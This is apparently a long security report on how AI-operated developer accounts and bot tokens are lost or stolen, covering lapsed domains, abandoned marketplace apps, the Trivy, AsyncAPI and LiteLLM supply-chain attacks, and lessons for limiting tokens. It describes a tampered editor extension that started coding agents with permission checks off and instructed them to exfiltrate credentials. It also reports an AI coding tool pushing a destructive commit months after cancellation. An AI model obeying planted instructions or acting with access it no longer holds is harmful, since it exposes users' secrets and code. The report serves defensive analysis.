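Only the number of domains comes from data. The two factors of ten are assumptions, and the result also depends on every account still being open and every service accepting the new domain owner. Ayrey writes that half of startups use Google for email but doesn't include this in the calculation, which would halve the result to five million. Kaspersky's *Attack on Google OAuth using abandoned domains* does include the 50% figure, and refers to hundreds of thousands of people and millions of accounts.

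Services may also delete a workspace after its owner stops paying, and some do check *sub*. If half of the five million accounts still existed, and half of those were at services that relied on the address alone, 1.25 million would be left. Both fractions are invented, and the estimate depends heavily on them, but nobody has measured either one. The estimate could also be too low, because password resets can expose companies that never used Google, and some startups had far more than ten employees. The evidence supports little more than an estimate of probably millions of accounts, possibly fewer.

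For AI-operated accounts, the total matters less than which accounts it includes. Most of the ten million accounts would belong to ordinary staff at companies that never ran an agent. But one operator's login may control an app that thousands of projects have installed, and a stranger who gets into the operator's old chat workspace may find keys that engineers pasted there.

### Code hosts and package registries

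Ayrey's list of opened accounts includes no code host. GitHub has accepted Google logins since July 2025, and *Social login with Google is now generally available* (GitHub, 2025) describes them as a replacement for the password. The announcement does not specify whether GitHub recognises a returning user by *sub* or by email address. Even if GitHub used the address, this would add little risk, because someone who controls the recovery mailbox can already reset the password.

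The second factor is a better barrier. GitHub requires most people who contribute code to have one, and a stranger who bought only a domain won't have it. Someone who bought the operator's servers might, if the operator kept the program that generates its login codes there.

A stranger who cannot pass the second factor may still be able to reuse the address. GitHub's *Unlink your email in case of 2FA lockout* (2023) announced an option that lets people who have lost their second factor detach an email address from the locked account and use it to open a new one. Whoever controls the operator's old mailbox could presumably do this too. The new account would have none of the old one's roles, but a maintainer who recognised the address might trust it.

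Deleting a retired agent's account carries a risk, because GitHub makes the user name available to anyone after 90 days. A stranger could then register the name and gain the agent's trusted status in any project that lists trusted contributors by user name. According to GitHub's *Personal account reference*, GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner and repository name if the repository was popular enough, for example if it had more than 100 clones in the week before deletion. This protects people who download from the old repository, but it does not reserve the user name.

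Smaller developer services may be more exposed. *Account Linking and Invitation-Only OIDC* (Shin, 2026) announced that the developer service Hive would treat Google and GitHub logins with the same email address as one account. Porter's *Can I change my login method from GitHub to Google?* describes the same approach at a platform where developers run their applications. Automatic linking can undo the benefit of *sub*, because the service attaches a stranger's new identifier to the old account when the email addresses match. If the operator's agent runs on such a platform, the new domain owner might get the agent's secrets along with the login.

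Ory's *Account linking* shows that a service can avoid this. Ory, which supplies login systems to other companies, automatically links Google accounts only if they use a gmail.com address. It excludes Google Workspace accounts because an attacker can register an expired domain. For most other login providers, Ory first asks the user to prove control of the existing account.

TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks* reports that in 2022 someone bought the lapsed domain behind a PyPI package called ctx and used it to deliver malware. PyPI ran its first bulk check for expired domains in April 2025 and began checking daily that June. When a domain enters the 30-day redemption period, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and sends no password resets to them. By August 2025, it had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses.

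PyPI planned to check each domain every 30 days. Because the redemption period also lasts 30 days, these checks should catch most expired domains before a stranger can register them. However, registrars don't all follow the standard timetable, so the checks may miss a few.

Accounts that have been active on PyPI since the start of 2024 also have a second factor. An attacker without it would have to go through account recovery, in which PyPI may ask for proof from other services the user controls. If those services use the same email address at the lapsed domain, the attacker may be able to provide that proof. PyPI therefore advises users to add a second address at a large provider such as Gmail and protect their other accounts with a second factor.

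These checks would not detect a sale like Polyfill's, because the domain never expires. PyPI assumes that the transfer of a live domain is a legitimate arrangement between buyer and seller. It usually is, but the package's users have no say in the sale and may never hear of it.

### Marketplace apps whose publishers have gone

An operator's domain can also lapse while its app stays listed in a marketplace and installed in customers' repositories. OhAuth, a research project at the identity security company Offroad, checked 2,890 listings for such cases, 1,295 of them on GitHub Marketplace and the rest on Google's. Help Net Security reported the results in *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish*. The original report is titled *Introducing OhAuth and the state of OAuth app exposure*, according to NHIMG's *OAuth marketplace listings do not equal approval or safe access* (June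 2026).

The audit found 206 apps with dead publisher domains. It also found 89 apps whose publisher domains, 85 in total, were available for anyone to buy from an ordinary registrar. A buyer could send email from the domain that passes the standard checks for forged senders, or try to recover the publisher's account and take over the app.

Help Net Security does not break these figures down by marketplace. On GitHub, 346 of the apps had access to code, 183 could reach build pipelines and 107 could reach organisation settings. If GitHub's listings had the average rate of problems, about 40 would have a domain for sale. If those 40 were as likely as the others to have access to code, about 11 of them would have it. This is a rough guess, because the two marketplaces may differ a lot, but it suggests that GitHub has few enough of these dangerous apps to check by hand.

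Someone who bought the domain would still need to pass the second factor on the publisher's GitHub account or talk their way through account recovery. They could then create a new private key for the app and reach every repository where it was installed. Offroad identified apps where this might be possible, but Help Net Security's report includes no case of someone doing it.

Marketplaces do little to catch the problem because they review apps mainly before listing them. Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, said that a listing and the domain behind it can "later drift apart", with too little checking afterwards. Offroad told Google and GitHub about its findings two weeks before publishing them. Neither company treated them as a vulnerability that needed immediate action, and none of the reported apps had changed by publication. PyPI automatically checks for expired domains every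 day, and GitHub could probably do the same for its 1,295 listings.

### Access after a subscription ends

A vendor that stays in business can also keep access it no longer needs. When a customer cancels an AI coding tool, the payments stop, but GitHub separately records the permission the customer gave the tool. Unless the vendor gives up that access or the customer revokes it, the tool may still be able to change code.

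Gerasimov's *GitHub Access Persists After AI Coding Tool Subscription Cancellation* describes a developer who had cancelled a subscription to Rork, an AI tool for building mobile apps. Seven months later, at 3 a.m. on the night after the developer's app launched, Rork's agent reportedly pushed a commit that changed 1,719 files and deleted 277,977 lines. The commit moved the code into a subfolder, added 100-megabyte binary files and restored a dependency that made the app crash.

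The story is hard to assess because Gerasimov names neither the developer nor the repository and includes no response from Rork. Some of the technical claims are also doubtful. Gerasimov warns that a GitHub App's tokens keep working after the app is uninstalled, but an app's one-hour installation tokens work only where the app is installed. Gerasimov also rates three remedies as 100%, 90% and 70% effective without explaining how these figures were measured.

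If the commit did happen as described, it is more likely that Rork pushed an outdated copy of the project over the current one than that an attacker made the commit. Pushing an old copy would delete recent work and restore an old dependency. An attacker who wanted to reach the app's users would have little reason to make such obvious changes, because the same access would have allowed a two-line change that was harder to notice.

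Gerasimov also reports that two other coding tools, Cursor and Codex, kept full push access for months after cancellation. This claim is easier to believe, because it only requires that nobody revoked their permissions. GitHub's one-year limit on unused OAuth tokens would not have protected the Rork customer, who had cancelled seven months earlier.

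## How the account's credentials are stolen

An operator can lose control of an AI-operated account even when the operator's business is healthy and the agent is working normally. A thief who copies one of the account's tokens can immediately act as the account. The operator's own copy still works, so nothing appears to be missing.

The automated accounts in the best-documented thefts of 2026, aqua-bot and asyncapi-bot, were conventional bots that did routine release work. The incident reports give no indication that a language model chose their actions. The cases are still relevant to AI-operated accounts because a code host treats a valid token the same way whether a script, an AI agent or a person normally uses it.

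### Secrets in public code

When a developer commits a token to a public repository, anyone can copy it. Deleting the token in the next commit removes it from the current files, but Git keeps the earlier version. The copy stops working only when the token expires or somebody revokes it.

*New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) describes how attackers used two GitHub accounts, henrywoo and kitao, to add a malicious workflow to hundreds of repositories on 8 October 2026. The workflow, a file of instructions for GitHub Actions, had a name that suggested a security audit. It stole secrets stored for the build pipeline and searched each repository's full history for keys to cloud and AI services, including keys that developers had since deleted.

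Researchers at Socket found the file in tens of thousands of repositories, some of them inactive for ten years. One belonged to Uber, where henrywoo still had write access as the project's original author. The attackers had evidently gone through everything the two accounts could reach. Socket confirmed that the workflow had run, but it had not seen any resulting malicious packages on PyPI or on crates.io, the Rust package registry.

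Attackers also use leaked tokens for reconnaissance. Datadog Security Labs tracked campaigns that sent GitHub bulk queries about organisations, users and repositories. Some campaigns used tokens that real users had posted by accident or had stolen from their compromised computers. Datadog notes that such mapping rarely gives an attacker meaningful access by itself. However, it could show someone with a stolen agent token which projects the token can access.

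### Developers' machines

A coding agent on a developer's computer runs alongside everything else the developer has installed. In May 2026, a malicious extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code compromised a GitHub employee's device. The attackers used it to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to Sophos (2026), and reportedly offered the data for sale at $50,000 or more. GitHub replaced credentials and isolated the affected machines. It believes the attackers did not reach customers' repositories.

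In February 2026, another malicious extension tried to use developers' own AI agents to steal credentials. It was a tampered version of the extension for Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. The attacker published two versions on OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. When a developer opened a project, the extension silently started whichever of five AI coding agents it found on the machine, with their permission checks turned off.

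*Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) analyses the instructions that the agents received. The first version, about 2,000 words long, presented the task as a compliance investigation. It told the agent to collect passwords, keys and financial data and send them through every channel it could find, such as email and workplace chat. The second version told the agent to list the available tools, logins and tokens, then upload the list to a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account. The attacker would not have needed a server to receive the data, and the upload would have looked like ordinary GitHub traffic.

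*Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) reports that the two versions were available for about 34 hours. Nobody has published the number of installations, and Cohen found no public repository of the kind the second version was meant to create. The technique is well documented but has no confirmed victims. Robert also reports that a former Aqua employee revoked the publishing token, which suggests the token still depended on the account of someone who had left the company.

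### A build pipeline robbed in one morning

Thieves target build pipelines because these hold the credentials for changing and releasing software. GitHub Actions' pull_request_target trigger runs a workflow with the receiving project's permissions, even when a stranger proposed the change. This is reasonably safe if the workflow only does something like adding a label, but if it also runs code from the pull request, that code can access the project's secrets.

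AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages, had such a workflow for previewing documentation changes. The flaw was already public. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) describes the attack of 14 July 2026. At 05:11 UTC an attacker opened a pull request that made the workflow run malicious code. By 05:17 that code had sent out a GitHub token for asyncapi-bot, the account that made the project's releases. Between 05:03 and 06:14, eight accounts opened 36 spam pull requests offering fake donation pages, apparently to hide the malicious one.

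The attacker began pushing code as asyncapi-bot at 05:40. The first attempts did not produce a release because the project's release job published a new version only if the commit message began with certain words, such as "fix:". The attacker changed the message, pushed the final malicious commit at 07:05 and had a release on npm by 07:10, less than two hours after the theft.

The attack affected four packages that together normally have more than 3 million weekly downloads, though this figure does not measure how many people installed the malicious versions. Those versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. The attacker had used the stolen GitHub token to start AsyncAPI's own pipeline, so the record correctly named that pipeline, and a user who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

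GitHub lists asyncapi-bot as an ordinary user account, not as the bot of a GitHub App. This may have mattered, because an app's installation token lasts one hour, and one stolen at 05:17 would have expired before the final push. But the attacker had write access within 23 minutes of the theft, and might have finished within the hour if they had known about the limit.

### The theft of aqua-bot's token

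Trivy's pipeline had the same kind of flaw, and the consequences were much worse. The vulnerable workflow dated from October 2025. BoostSecurity, a company that scans public build pipelines, detected it that November, about three months before anyone is known to have exploited it.

At 00:18 UTC on 27 February 2026, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request on Trivy. The account added the malicious change within a minute and then closed the request, but the workflow was already running. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* (2026) reports that the attacker's collection address last received data nine minutes after the change, and concludes that the token probably arrived then.

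The stolen secret was a personal access token belonging to aqua-bot, the service account that ran much of the release work for Aqua's open-source projects. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, counted at least 33 workflows across the organisation that used the token. The attacker's later actions show that the token could write to several repositories, so a mistake in one workflow had exposed far more than Trivy's code.

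Published accounts disagree about who stole the token. Cohen attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, an account that attacked several well-known projects in the same two days, and dates it to 28 February. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* names MegaGame10418. The timing makes MegaGame10418 the more likely thief. According to the maintainers' audit log, which Robert reproduces, somebody was misusing the token by 12:01 on 27 February, about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request on Trivy.

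The two names probably belong to one attacker. A Trivy maintainer who examined the log thought so, and Proulx notes that aqua-bot later created branches named with the same robot and lobster emoji that hackerbot-claw used. If so, the disagreement is mostly about which of the attacker's accounts did what.

The hackerbot-claw profile described its owner as an "autonomous security research agent", and Robert accepts that an AI bot acted without a human. Cohen concludes that a person made the main decisions and used a language model to write and send the attacks, because the account's own repository recorded ten manually started jobs among 69, grouped into four working sessions, and the targets seemed carefully chosen. Cohen's reading seems better, though the speed of the attempts shows that much of the work was automated.

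The attacker used the token to bypass the protection on Trivy's main branch, delete 97 releases and make the repository private. The token also gave access to the credentials for publishing Aqua's editor extensions, so the attacker could publish the tampered extension under Aqua's name.

### Why replacing the credentials failed

Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. Proulx first reported that the company had never replaced the aqua-bot token, but corrected this after another researcher, Adnan Khan, noticed a gap in the scheduled jobs that used it. The jobs failed six times in a row from 28 February and recovered on the evening of 1 March. Proulx takes this as evidence that Aqua replaced the token, but the attacker may instead have revoked it, as hackerbot-claw claimed to have done.

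The audit log records the deletion of Trivy's releases at 00:14 on 1 March, when those jobs were still failing. If both records are right, the attacker already had another working credential.

According to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), replacing the credentials took a few days and the team did not revoke all the old ones at once. The attacker could have used an old credential that still worked to steal the new ones. The simpler explanation in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), that some of the old credentials remained valid, could also be true.

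Suppose a pipeline holds tokens A and B, and a thief has copied both. The project replaces A on Monday and B on Wednesday. On Tuesday the thief uses B to run a job in the pipeline and reads the new A. After Wednesday the thief still has access through the new A, but the project believes the problem is over. It is safer to revoke every credential before issuing new ones, although this will stop releases for a while.

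On 19 March an attacker used aqua-bot to release a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The attacker also altered trivy-action, the component that projects use to run Trivy inside GitHub Actions. Projects often refer to such a component by a version tag, a label that someone with enough access can move to different code. The attacker moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code. According to Proulx, more than 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action. Any that used a moved tag fetched the malicious code on their next run, even though their owners had changed nothing.

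The malicious code copied the secrets it could find and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The poisoned Trivy release was available for about three hours and the altered tags for about twelve.

The attacker also used aqua-bot to delete the discussion where users had been sharing information about the February attack. When a new discussion opened, 47 accounts posted generic praise there within 12 seconds, burying the technical comments. Two-thirds of those accounts were more than two years old, and Proulx suspects somebody had hijacked or bought them.

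Aqua contained the attack that evening but found on 22 March that the attacker had returned. Two more malicious versions had appeared on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, and some of Aqua's internal repositories had become public. The maintainers eventually reset every credential, and the maintainer itaysk (2026) announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that none of the earlier ones still worked.

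The malware's code contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua describes the February and March incidents as stages of one attack, but Trend Micro attributes the first to MegaGame10418 and the second to TeamPCP. No public evidence establishes whether MegaGame10418 and TeamPCP are the same people or whether the stolen access passed from one to the other.

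### From the poisoned scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 AI services. Its developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* found that LiteLLM's script always installed the newest version of Trivy, so it fetched the compromised one.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, listed two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read the token for uploading packages to PyPI, which it did not need to check code.

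The poisoned Trivy release was available only on the evening of 19 March, so the theft probably happened then. An attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The stolen token had therefore kept working for about four and a half days. Aqua had published its warning and guidance on 20 March, so LiteLLM's developers could have replaced the token in time if they had realised their pipeline was affected.

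The attacker uploaded both versions directly to PyPI and added no malicious code to LiteLLM's main branch on GitHub, so a reviewer who read every change in the repository would have seen nothing unusual. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM initially suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM releases, and malicious releases of a second package, telnyx, to an exposed API token. PyPI's explanation is probably better because the registry can see how an upload was authorised, and because the explanation fits the exposed credentials that Dholakia and Jaff describe.

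LiteLLM's developers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while Trend Micro gives roughly three hours. Trend Micro also puts the package's downloads at 3.4 million a day. If these were spread evenly, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Both numbers include people and machines fetching older, safe versions, so the number of malicious copies was presumably lower. (LiteLLM had another compromised release in October 2026, which a later section examines.)

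### Tools that an agent installs

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, helped to expose the LiteLLM attack while testing a plug-in for AI agents in the code editor Cursor. The plug-in depended on LiteLLM, so installing it also installed the malicious version. A bug in the malware then started so many processes that affected machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued for days or weeks without this bug.

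McMahon got LiteLLM through a plug-in without choosing to install it, as would an agent that added the same plug-in to finish a task. The second malicious version ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. It searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials, registry tokens and keys for AI services. An agent with access to a publishing token could therefore have had it stolen after installing something that seemed unrelated to publishing.

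Attackers can also use stolen tokens to spread malware to more tools. On 20 March, less than a day after the Trivy attack, TeamPCP released a program that took npm tokens from compromised pipelines, listed every package each token could publish, and uploaded infected versions. According to Trend Micro, it infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute, which would have left a maintainer who noticed the first infected release no time to stop the rest.

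### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

Attackers can use hijacked accounts to collect credentials for more accounts. In a campaign reported in November 2026, they used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to research by the security company Aikido cited in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. The attackers presented the pull requests as notes on a dependency audit, but opened them to find out which repositories the accounts could change.

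More than 10,000 of the pull requests went to repositories that the hijacked accounts did not own but could access. Where an account had write access, the attackers altered the project's automation to run a script of about 1,500 lines that searched for cloud credentials, registry tokens and keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic. At least 1,835 repositories, about 3% of those probed, ran the script and lost credentials. Each may have held several secrets.

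The attackers often removed their changes and deleted the logs, sometimes within a minute. The script also created new credentials and altered settings in cloud accounts, so that the attackers could keep their access after the victims replaced the stolen credentials. Some malicious PHP packages and two versions of Go modules also appeared. The researchers thought that projects that publish automatically after every change might have released these by accident.

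Aikido's researchers did not explain how the attackers obtained the 4,837 accounts. It is also unclear whether AI agents operated any of them, so the campaign can't be used to estimate how often thieves take over agents' accounts.

In an earlier campaign, on 18 May 2026, the attackers pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories in about six hours, using stolen personal access tokens or deploy keys (keys attached to a repository instead of a person). They disguised the commits as routine automation by making them under four invented names, such as build-bot and ci-bot, according to The Hacker News (2026). A maintainer used to ignoring small commits from bots could easily have overlooked them.

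### From conventional bots to AI agents

The methods used against aqua-bot and asyncapi-bot would work just as well against an AI agent whose token was stored in the same pipeline, though the result might be less serious. Aqua-bot was valuable because it could release software across an organisation, and many AI agents have much narrower access. An agent that only proposes changes from its own fork has no release rights, so a thief would gain little beyond its name and reputation.

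Coding agents are also more exposed because they may install something new for each task, while a release bot normally runs the same few tools each time. Agents need keys for the AI services they use, and the LiteLLM and November malware searched for such keys. The malware in the AsyncAPI packages modified Claude Code's settings so that it could persist on a developer's machine.

Aqua-bot's regular pattern of activity helped expose the theft. BoostSecurity's monitoring flagged the account on 19 March because a burst of deleted tags and new releases did not match its usual work. Even if a coding agent is less predictable, its first release should stand out.

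### Long life, broad permission and use from anywhere

In each of these thefts, the credential stayed valid long enough for the thief to use it. The times below come from the incident reports, except the two marked "probably", which are inferred from those reports.

| Credential | Stolen | Used | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| aqua-bot's first token | 27 February, about 00:27 | 27 February, 12:01 | 11½ hours |
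| Trivy's remaining or replacement credentials | Probably by early March | 19 March, 17:43 | About two weeks |
| LiteLLM's PyPI token | Probably 19 March, evening | 24 March, 10:39 | 4½ days |
| asyncapi-bot's token | 14 July, 05:17 | 14 July, 05:40 to 07:05 | 23 minutes to 1¾ hours |

With a one-hour limit, the first three credentials would have expired before the thieves are known to have tried them. The limit would not stop a thief who expects it and automates the next step. During the February campaign, hackerbot-claw also attacked awesome-go, a popular list of Go software. Cohen found that the attacker sent out the job's temporary token just 11 minutes after confirming that code would run there. Nobody has established whether the attacker used the token before it expired.

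Permissions were also broader than the tasks required. Aqua-bot's token, exposed through one vulnerable workflow, gave access to several repositories, and LiteLLM's scanning step could read publishing credentials. Most of the leaked PyPI tokens in GitGuardian's sample were similarly broad. Narrower tokens would not have prevented these thefts, but a thief who steals a token limited to one repository needs a different token to access any other.

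The thieves could also use the stolen credentials on their own computers. The aqua-bot account published seven altered releases of setup-trivy, the component that installs Trivy, without any job running in that project's pipeline. PyPI accepted the LiteLLM uploads although they did not come from LiteLLM's pipeline. These services checked that the token was valid, but nothing restricted its use to the machine where it belonged. Hardware-held keys, covered in a later section, are meant to add that restriction.

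## The LiteLLM release of October 2026, step by step

On 21 October 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python library that thieves had already compromised in March. The attacker got in through a platform that LiteLLM's developers used to run coding agents, and the first GitHub token they stole was the one the agents used. That makes the attack the closest documented case to the takeover of an AI-operated account. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the agents did anything wrong.

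The fullest account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, respectively. It replaced several status updates that had turned out to be partly wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), written in Korean earlier the same day, still gives the company's first theory, that the token came from the logs of an internet-facing deployment. Many of the exact times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

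| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | Someone at LiteLLM commits the agent platform's master key to a public repository |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and takes the agents' GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker runs workflows that steal two engineers' tokens |
| Week of the attack | LiteLLM relaxes its rule for approving releases |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the source of the release |
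| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

### A key that nobody revoked

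Judging by its path, the file that leaked the key was a configuration file for the coding agent OpenCode. The key gave access to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for hosting agents that open pull requests on GitHub.

LiteLLM's team noticed the mistake quickly. They overwrote the commit with a force push, which replaces a branch's recorded history, and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit gave little protection, because GitHub can still show an overwritten commit to anyone who has its identifier, and Jensen and Wang link to the old file in their report. The attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak, and may have copied it in May or found it much later.

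The team had the right procedure but left one item unfinished. Revoking that key and then checking that the platform refused it was the smallest change that would have stopped the attack. An automatic limit of at most 90 days, like the one on npm's publishing tokens, would also have stopped it, because the key would have expired by 25 August, at least 46 days before the attacker used it.

### An owner's token for the agents

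The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. LiteLLM's developers gave it one belonging to the owner of their GitHub organisation, who controls all its repositories, members and settings. The token came from GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program, which receives an OAuth token when a developer signs in. Copying that token was presumably the quickest way to get an experiment running, but the owner's account became an AI-operated account whenever the agents used the token.

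The token gave the attacker the owner's access to every repository. The owner's second factor did not prevent this, because GitHub CLI gets its token after the second factor is checked. Jensen and Wang add that GitHub doesn't require the second factor again when someone uses such a token for a sensitive action.

The agents needed far less access than this. On a public repository, a machine user with only the read role could have opened their pull requests from a fork, and the attacker could have done little with its token.

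If the agents had to push branches to private repositories, a GitHub App restricted to those repositories would have been the next best choice. The attacker could still have stolen the app's private key from the platform, but the key would have given no control over the organisation. GitHub Apps also need a separate permission to edit workflow files, and the attacker's next step depended on adding workflows.

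### Eleven days without an alarm

On the evening of 10 October, the attacker pushed commits to temporary branches in two repositories. The commits contained workflows that sent the build pipeline's secrets to an outside address. The rules protecting the main branch did not apply because the workflows ran from new branches. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes.

The secrets included GitHub CLI tokens for two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems, where they mainly looked for keys to AI services.

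These workflows were a chance to catch the attacker before any user was at risk. Zanki (2026) drew attention to them in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, a post for Socket, but only after the malicious release. An automatic alert when somebody deletes the record of a job that has just run would probably have been enough to catch the attacker. Developers have little reason to do this in normal work, and the alert would have given LiteLLM about ten and a half days to investigate.

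Keeping engineers' personal tokens out of the pipeline would have helped less. The attacker would have had fewer identities to use, but could still have used the owner's.

### Pointing the pipeline at another repository

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March, and named preventing "release tampering" as one of the principles behind the new pipeline. According to Park, the company moved releases to a separate repository, adopted trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images. Trusted publishing should have prevented a repeat of the March attack, which used a stolen PyPI token, so the October attacker had to go through the pipeline itself.

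The attacker first proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. Because very few people could approve changes there, the attacker could not get the proposal merged. The attacker then used the owner's token to override and disable the restrictions, and pushed the change directly. The new source was Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen.

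LiteLLM's own pipeline then built the attacker's code, signed the images and published everything. Trusted publishing did not block this because the request came from the right pipeline. As with the provenance records in the AsyncAPI attack, the signatures on the images were genuine, but they could not show that the code came from the right repository.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) compared the source archive on PyPI with the project's public history. Apart from five edited files, the archive matched a later commit from the same morning, not the commit tagged as version 1.107.0. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added one line to a configuration file, which put a folder of malicious files into the installable package. The source archive left out the folder, so that line was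 the only visible sign of it there.

A tool that compared every release with its tag would have flagged this one. It might also have flagged earlier, harmless releases because of the four routine edits, and a team that gets a warning for every release may stop reading the warnings.

The smallest reliable fix at this step would have been to keep the release repository in a separate organisation, where the owner whose token the agents used had no role. Stricter rules in the same organisation would not have been enough, because anyone with the owner's token could have disabled them.

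### The approval device

Normally, an authorised engineer must start a LiteLLM release, and a special account must then approve it. That account works only from a physical device in the company's office, so someone elsewhere with a stolen token cannot approve a release.

In the week of the attack, LiteLLM wanted to release more often and add bug fixes to older versions, so it temporarily replaced its release rule with one that let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it, so the approval was not an independent check.

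Jensen and Wang argue that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the device rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens to keep suspicious entries out of the audit logs. The argument seems right, although the company has an interest in playing down its own decision. An attacker who had just disabled the restrictions on the release repository could probably have changed one more setting. An extra log entry would have mattered only if someone, or an automatic alert, had been watching. It was between 3 and 5 a.m. Pacific time, and LiteLLM had not stopped the release when the attacker disabled the other restrictions.

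The timing leaves it unclear whether the attacker was waiting for LiteLLM to relax the device rule. They had the owner's token for more than a week while the rule was in force, but published only after the company relaxed it. They may simply have been preparing, since litellm.dev, the lookalike domain that received the stolen data, was registered on 13 October. But they could also read the company's repositories and may have noticed the change. If they were waiting for it, keeping the device rule would have delayed the attack and given LiteLLM longer to discover the earlier thefts.

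LiteLLM could have approved releases more often without giving up the device, for example by setting up a second device for another member of staff. This would have closed the easy route, but not the one through the owner's token. To close that one, the package registry would have to require the approval itself, as npm's staged publishing does, so that nobody could remove the requirement by changing a setting on GitHub.

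The owner's token could override both the branch protection and the approval rule, so these controls, though separate, were not independent. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's first incident report as saying that the attacker exploited "multiple independent security controls". Because one token could override both controls, revoking the master key or giving the agents a weaker token would have given more protection than adding another rule on GitHub.

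### From publication to quarantine

Upwind researcher Lidor Machluf reported the attack just after 5 a.m. Pacific time, 27 minutes after the malicious version appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's team became aware of the release nearly an hour later. PyPI quarantined it 104 minutes after publication. The Docker images stayed up longer because the team had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

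About half of the 104 minutes therefore passed between the outside report and the team learning of the attack. If the report had immediately woken someone who could act, and the remaining work had taken just as long, the version would have been available for about 50 minutes.

LiteLLM then locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not reached. It also began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had seen. This was a sensible precaution, because in March Aqua's failure to replace all its credentials had led to LiteLLM's own compromise.

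### Downloads and victims

The security company Wiz put downloads of the malicious version at about 49,000. Martin writes that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but the download count doesn't establish this. As Park points out, it includes downloads by mirrors, which keep copies of packages, and by the caches of build pipelines. One company's pipeline may also download the same package many times. But the figure covers only PyPI, so it leaves out anyone who ran the Docker images.

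Trend Micro's March figure was 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, LiteLLM would have had about 245,000 downloads across all versions in 104 minutes, and roughly one in five would have been malicious. Many of the others presumably came from users who had fixed their installations to an older version. The comparison is rough because the daily rate may have changed since March and downloads vary through the day.

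The malware collected cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools from infected machines. It also searched LiteLLM's database, where an organisation may store the keys to every AI service it uses. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft to files that Python loads automatically when it starts, much as in March. A second component checked every hour for new code to run.

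This also complicated the cleanup. The standard installer, pip, is a Python program, so running it to install a safe version would start the malware again. Park therefore tells users to delete the malicious files first.

According to Martin, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. But some thefts clearly succeeded, because within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill. The attacker had looked for the same kind of access inside LiteLLM, so LLMjacking was probably at least part of the motive. The number of victims remains unknown.

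### Which parts were specific to agents?

Most of this could have happened to a project that never used an AI agent. Developers forget to revoke leaked keys, store personal tokens in build pipelines and relax release rules when they are busy. Conventional bots can also have too much access, as aqua-bot did. If LiteLLM had stored the owner's token in an ordinary deployment tool, an attacker who broke into that tool could have followed the same steps.

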